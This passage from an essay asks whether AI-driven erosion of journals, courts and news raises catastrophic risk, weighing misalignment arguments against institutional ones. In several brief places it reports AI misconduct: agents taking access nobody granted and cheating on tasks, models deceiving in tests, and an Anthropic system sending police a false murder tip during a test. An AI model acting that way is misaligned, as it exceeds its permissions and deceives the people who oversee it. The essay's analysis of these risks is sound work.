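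Both arguments therefore rely on extrapolation for their worst outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step in a chain doesn't support the whole chain, and that it is easier to show AI could cause severe disruption than to show it could cause extinction. A break-in at one company is far from a permanent loss of control, and false references in some papers are at least as far from the collapse of civilisation. But researchers have documented moderate harm to institutions across millions of papers and thousands of court cases, whereas the evidence for the misalignment argument consists of a few striking incidents, though the stakes are much higher.

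### Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about both

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of catastrophe by either route. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the outcome was already fixed, and more measurements showed what it would be. By contrast, no amount of observation now would tell us whether a nuclear war will happen.

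They think the paperclip story ignores how organisations adopt technology. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system with such poor judgment would never get control of anything important. They accept that some AI models already behave deceptively in tests, but regard this as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect the deception.

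The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against putting "speculative" risks in a separate category and giving them low priority. The asteroid comparison partly supports this objection. Astronomers had seven years to take more measurements before 2032, but research on misalignment may not settle the question before somebody builds a dangerous system. The AI Futures Project also rejects the claim that outside controls are enough if the system has the wrong aims.

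The Hugging Face incident counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They expected systems to earn access to important things gradually, by behaving well with less important ones, but the agents took access nobody had given them. Other parts of the account hold up fairly well. OpenAI did stop and change its procedures, and the test environment was poorly isolated, a fault that ordinary security work can fix.

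*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026) describes its position as a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. Kapoor and Narayanan write that many safety researchers see the incidents as a crisis for alignment and expect the problem to get harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning. If those researchers are right, better security around the test environment will only delay the problem, but it may be most of the solution if the incidents were mainly security failures. A useful test would be whether agents keep looking for ways to cheat after companies secure the environment and stop setting impossible tasks.

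Narayanan and Kapoor are less reassuring about institutions. Their 2025 essay lists a polluted information ecosystem and the decline of the free press among the risks that become far more important if AI is a normal technology. They compare these risks with the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution, which people caused by using machines in their own interests. They say this shift of focus roughly follows Kasirzadeh's distinction. But they also say her account still depends heavily on attackers, while theirs requires only "the current path of capitalism".

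They also think such risks are unlikely to be existential. By their definition, the claim that thinning could end in permanent collapse is speculative, but thinning itself is not, because studies have already found some of the harm. Yet the Industrial Revolution is only partly reassuring, because factory workers could see their injuries and organise against the conditions that caused them, while readers of a thinning journal may not know they have lost anything.

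## Whether weaker institutions make other catastrophes more likely

Less reliable journals, courts and newspapers probably wouldn't end civilisation by themselves. But they could make a catastrophe more likely if they failed to notice another danger in time, or if people no longer believed their warnings.

### Risk factors and epistemic security

The philosopher Toby Ord calls a condition like this a risk factor. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, he distinguishes risk factors from the dangers themselves, much as doctors distinguish smoking from lung cancer. His main example is a war between great powers, which probably wouldn't kill everyone but could lead countries to build more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating against other threats. Ord measures a factor's contribution by comparing the current total risk of existential catastrophe with what it would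 be without the factor.

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, use "epistemic security" to mean a society's ability to keep producing, sharing and judging reliable information when something threatens to disrupt it. They treat it as a security matter because a democracy needs reliable information to act together in a crisis such as a pandemic. Thinning would reduce epistemic security by making the information worse, and distrust would reduce it because an accurate warning does little good if half the public ignores it.

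In a hypothetical example, a dangerous virus has a 5% chance of escaping from a laboratory, and the response has a 20% chance of failing if it does. The chance of catastrophe is then 5% × 20% = 1%. If weaker institutions raise the chance of a failed response to 30%, the chance of catastrophe rises to 1.5%. The same institutions help with many hazards. With four unrelated hazards of this size, weaker institutions would raise the chance of at least one catastrophe from 3.9% to 5.9%.

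The multiplication assumes that weaker institutions don't change the 5% chance of an escape. If bad research on laboratory safety also raised that chance to 6%, the result would be 1.8%.

It also assumes that the response depends heavily on these institutions. For a sudden takeover by a misaligned AI, the response might fail 95% of the time with excellent journals and courts and 96% of the time with poor ones. The chance of catastrophe would then rise only from 4.75% to 4.8%.

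Finally, the illustration treats the response as a single barrier. There are usually several barriers between a hazard and a catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions may support more than one. Suppose a company's safety team and a government regulator each miss a dangerous AI model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. But if half of each one's misses happen because the same unsound study misled them both, that rises to about 11%. Unreliable research could therefore do more damage than a fault in any single barrier, because many barriers may rely on it.

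AI could also improve the response. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI could make it much easier or much harder for people to work out what is true, and that feedback loops could push society a long way in either direction. If better tools cut the chance of a failed response to 15%, the chance of catastrophe in the first example would fall to 0.75%. Whether thinning is a risk factor depends on how much it changes the chance of a failed response, and none of the evidence on papers, filings and news stories measures this.

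### Three ways AI could weaken judgment

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, make a broad case that AI could damage people's shared ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The paper's 30 authors include Seger, Kasirzadeh and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They name three mechanisms, which they expect to strengthen one another:

- AI systems persuade and manipulate people.
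- People hand their thinking over to AI, which psychologists call cognitive offloading.
- People and AI systems learn from each other's output, and the range of ideas narrows (feedback loops).

The most direct evidence on persuasion comes from experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems changed people's minds more than either ordinary or expert human persuaders did, apparently because they could put more information into each conversation. People were very bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. But some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so AI could also persuade people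 of things that are true.

A warning may help people resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice that LLMs can sound confident while presenting information selectively, and that they can be instructed to persuade. One version also included which side the AI had been instructed to argue for, which people rarely know outside an experiment.

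In research on cognitive offloading, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. TecnoAndroid's *Epistemia, dalla Treccani all’Europa* (2026) describes five experiments in which more than 3,000 participants faced hard questions and could always say they didn't know. The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *دراسة*, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% with the AI's advice, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

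We can't infer much about ordinary use from the drop in accuracy, because the researchers chose questions that models usually get wrong, such as the colours of objects in films. The drop in "I don't know" answers matters more for the argument about catastrophe. An adviser who would once have told a minister that nobody knows whether a virus spreads through the air might now answer confidently.

None of this shows that people lose the ability to think for themselves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which people who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking. That is a correlation, and people less inclined to think critically may use AI more.

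Most of the evidence for feedback loops covers single steps. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) cites one study in which LLMs produced a narrower range of ideas than people did, and another in which writing with an opinionated LLM shifted people's stated views towards the model's. Marchal and colleagues describe a possible longer loop, in which one AI system reports a story that others absorb and repeat.

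*Quo Vadis?* (2026) gives an example close to this. Preprints credited to a fictional researcher described an invented disease, "bixonimania". ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity repeated it as real, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. But one false disease does not amount to a general narrowing of ideas, and the variety of words in scientific papers has so far held steady.

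Very little of this has to do with how easily AI can produce text. People in the persuasion experiments did get more claims than they could check, and a feedback loop needs machine-written text to circulate. But all three mechanisms could operate even if journals received no extra manuscripts. For example, a chatbot can mislead its user in a private conversation that no editor or judge sees. The studies of persuasion and offloading therefore can't confirm that thinning is under way, nor can counts of false references confirm that people are reasoning worse.

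Yang and colleagues end by warning that humanity's ability to deal with any large risk, whether or not it involves AI, may depend on how resilient its institutions are, and that it may be critical to act before that ability erodes. Damage to the institutions that verify knowledge would weaken people's means of detecting the damage itself, whereas most other kinds of damage leave people able to recognise and repair them. A polluted river, for example, doesn't stop chemists from measuring the pollution.

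That makes the warning hard to test, because a society that had lost this ability might not find out. But there is some evidence that society hasn't lost it so far. Researchers found the false references within a few years, and arXiv changed its rules when submissions rose.

### The epistemic flood

In a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues come closer to the argument about cheap text. They use "epistemic flood" for what happens when plausible content becomes far easier to produce than to check and correct. They stress that correcting a false claim takes more than finding out the truth. Somebody also has to find its different versions, trace where they came from, write a reply, and get the reply to people through the same crowded channels.

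Delay could matter a great deal in an emergency, because the truth may come out too late to guide what people do. If cases of a disease double every three days and a false rumour delays the response by six days, the response begins with four times as many cases.

The draft's main examples are fakes that people exposed. In January 2024, automated phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice told an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters to save their vote for November. Tracing the source took an investigation across several states. In March 2022, a crude fake video showed President Zelenskyy calling on Ukrainians to surrender, and his government had to spend time refuting it in the first weeks of the invasion. These cases show that responding to a fake can take much more effort than making one, but not that large amounts of plausible text have stopped a government from acting. The phone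 calls used a cloned voice, and the video came before general-purpose AI tools were widely available, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge.

Honest material can also overwhelm an institution. Public agencies must often, by law, consider comments on proposed rules, and the effort of writing a comment used to keep the number manageable. Suppose an agency proposes safety tests for AI models and receives 20,000 different, sensible comments. At ten minutes each, reading them would take more than 3,300 hours, or about a year of full-time work for two people. If the agency had to read them all before acting, companies might release several new models in the meantime.

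Verifying that each comment comes from a real person would stop one person from sending thousands, but officials would still learn little from a well-argued letter about how much its author knew or cared. If agencies charge fees or require complicated forms, they hear mostly from organisations that can afford lawyers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer panels of randomly chosen citizens, or online systems in which people vote on short statements. An agency could also use AI to sort the comments, but sorting errors would then affect who gets heard.

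The draft argues that AI safety researchers should care about weakening institutions because institutions have to decide what counts as "safe" and hold developers to it. If they weaken, society becomes less able to coordinate against catastrophic risks. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the draft doesn't estimate how large the effect is. An agency that is slow to read comments may still act quickly in an emergency, since governments can often suspend ordinary procedures.

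### From a flawed safety study to a bad decision

A government deciding whether a company may release a powerful new model often has little evidence to go on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments can act early on weak evidence or wait and risk acting too late. The evidence is now solid for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but for many future risks it comes from theory, modelling and laboratory studies. A single study can therefore strongly influence the decision.

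The researchers in this example examine a model's internal computations to find out how it produces its answers, a method called mechanistic interpretability. They find no sign of deception in the parts they examine and conclude that the model is honest, but the dangerous behaviour may come from a part they did not examine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns of this mistake.

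A careful referee would ask how much of the model the researchers had covered, but a hurried one might let an LLM write the review, as many ICLR referees seem to have done. An expert could then cite the published paper in testimony to officials who have no time to read it, and the government could approve the release.

Parts of this path have occurred separately. In the Minnesota case *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Stanford professor submitted an expert declaration supporting a state law against election deepfakes, and it cited articles that an LLM had invented. This was false evidence about AI in a dispute over an AI law, but the opposing lawyers noticed, and the judge excluded the declaration in January 2025. During a test, an Anthropic system submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. TecnoAndroid reports that the tip was blocked and had no effect on the investigation.

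Other checks have failed. Researchers repeated claims about the invented disease without noticing that it was made up, a Mississippi judge's order blocking a law contained invented material, and the sources for a federal health rule include a review that cited paper-mill articles. But in none of these cases did unsound safety research pass review and lead to a harmful decision about AI.

Even when the published research is sound, a company can release a dangerous model because it fears losing customers. Better peer review would help most where officials rely on published studies and take the time to weigh them.

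*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of eight principles for safety researchers, including full transparency, "red-teaming" (having people try to break a system or a claim) and regular audits of how uncertain the conclusions are. In the example, an audit would have required the researchers to state how much of the model they hadn't examined. But a code helps only if somebody checks that researchers follow it, and checking takes expert time, which is already in short supply.

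### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* relays her comments from WIRED. Her own main worry is that AI could cause catastrophic failures in nuclear operations, but she wants claims about harms on that scale to rest on evidence.

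*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025) reports survey experiments that tested whether this distraction happens. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

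This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide. It doesn't settle whether institutions get distracted. A parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings on AI has to divide them between topics, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. To find out, researchers would have to look at what legislatures, newspapers and funders did as talk of extinction became more common, and separate the effect of that talk from the effect of better AI models, which give people more reason to worry about both.

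Risk factors give one way to compare priorities. In the virus example with weaker institutions, the chance of catastrophe is 5% × 30% = 1.5%. Cutting either the 5% or the 30% by a third lowers that chance to 1%. If both cuts would work equally well, a funder who cares only about this catastrophe should choose the cheaper one. Better institutions would also help against other hazards and give people more reliable medicine, rulings and news even if no catastrophe came. But while a funder can often see what a safer laboratory costs, nobody knows how much it would cost to cut the chance of a failed response by a third.

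### Policies that serve both concerns

Some policies would help verifying institutions and also reduce the danger from misaligned AI.

| Policy | Benefit for verifying institutions | Benefit against misaligned AI | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits of published work | Show how much unsound work gets through | Show which safety research officials can rely on | Take many hours of expert time |
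| Records of how an AI system contributed to a decision | Let people challenge the decision in court | Help investigators find out what went wrong | Companies may withhold them as trade secrets |
| Proof that an account belongs to a real person | Limits mass submissions | Makes it harder for AI agents to pose as people | Can endanger anonymous sources |
| Slower development of the most advanced models | Gives institutions time to adapt | Gives researchers time to work on safety | May delay better checking tools |

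Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend versions of the middle two. They also want governments to simulate how an institution would cope with a flood of AI-generated submissions before it happens. Mediafax reports that Bengio supports slower development because it would give society time to prepare protections. Journals would still have to cope with existing models.

Tools for tracing evidence could serve both purposes too. Forethought's article *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* describes software that would show where a claim came from, what evidence it depends on and the best arguments on each side. In the example of the flawed safety study, such a tool might have shown the officials that several reports in favour of release relied on the same paper. But the article also suggests that most of the work may be getting people to want accurate beliefs, and an official who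 has already decided to approve the model has little reason to use the tool.

The two concerns can favor opposite policies on openness. Referees and courts can check a safety claim best if they see all the data and methods, but a full account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could also help attackers. Giving a few outside experts controlled access reduces that danger, but everyone else then has to trust those experts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also recommend capability thresholds that trigger restrictions. These mostly address the danger from advanced AI and would do nothing about false references.

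Many people who could referee machine-learning papers could also test AI systems for danger. If 100 of them each moved 40 hours a year from refereeing to testing, conferences would lose about 800 reviews, assuming five hours per review. That is about 1% of the reviews ICLR received for 2026. But if all 100 specialized in AI safety, the loss would fall mostly on safety papers, which few other referees can judge.
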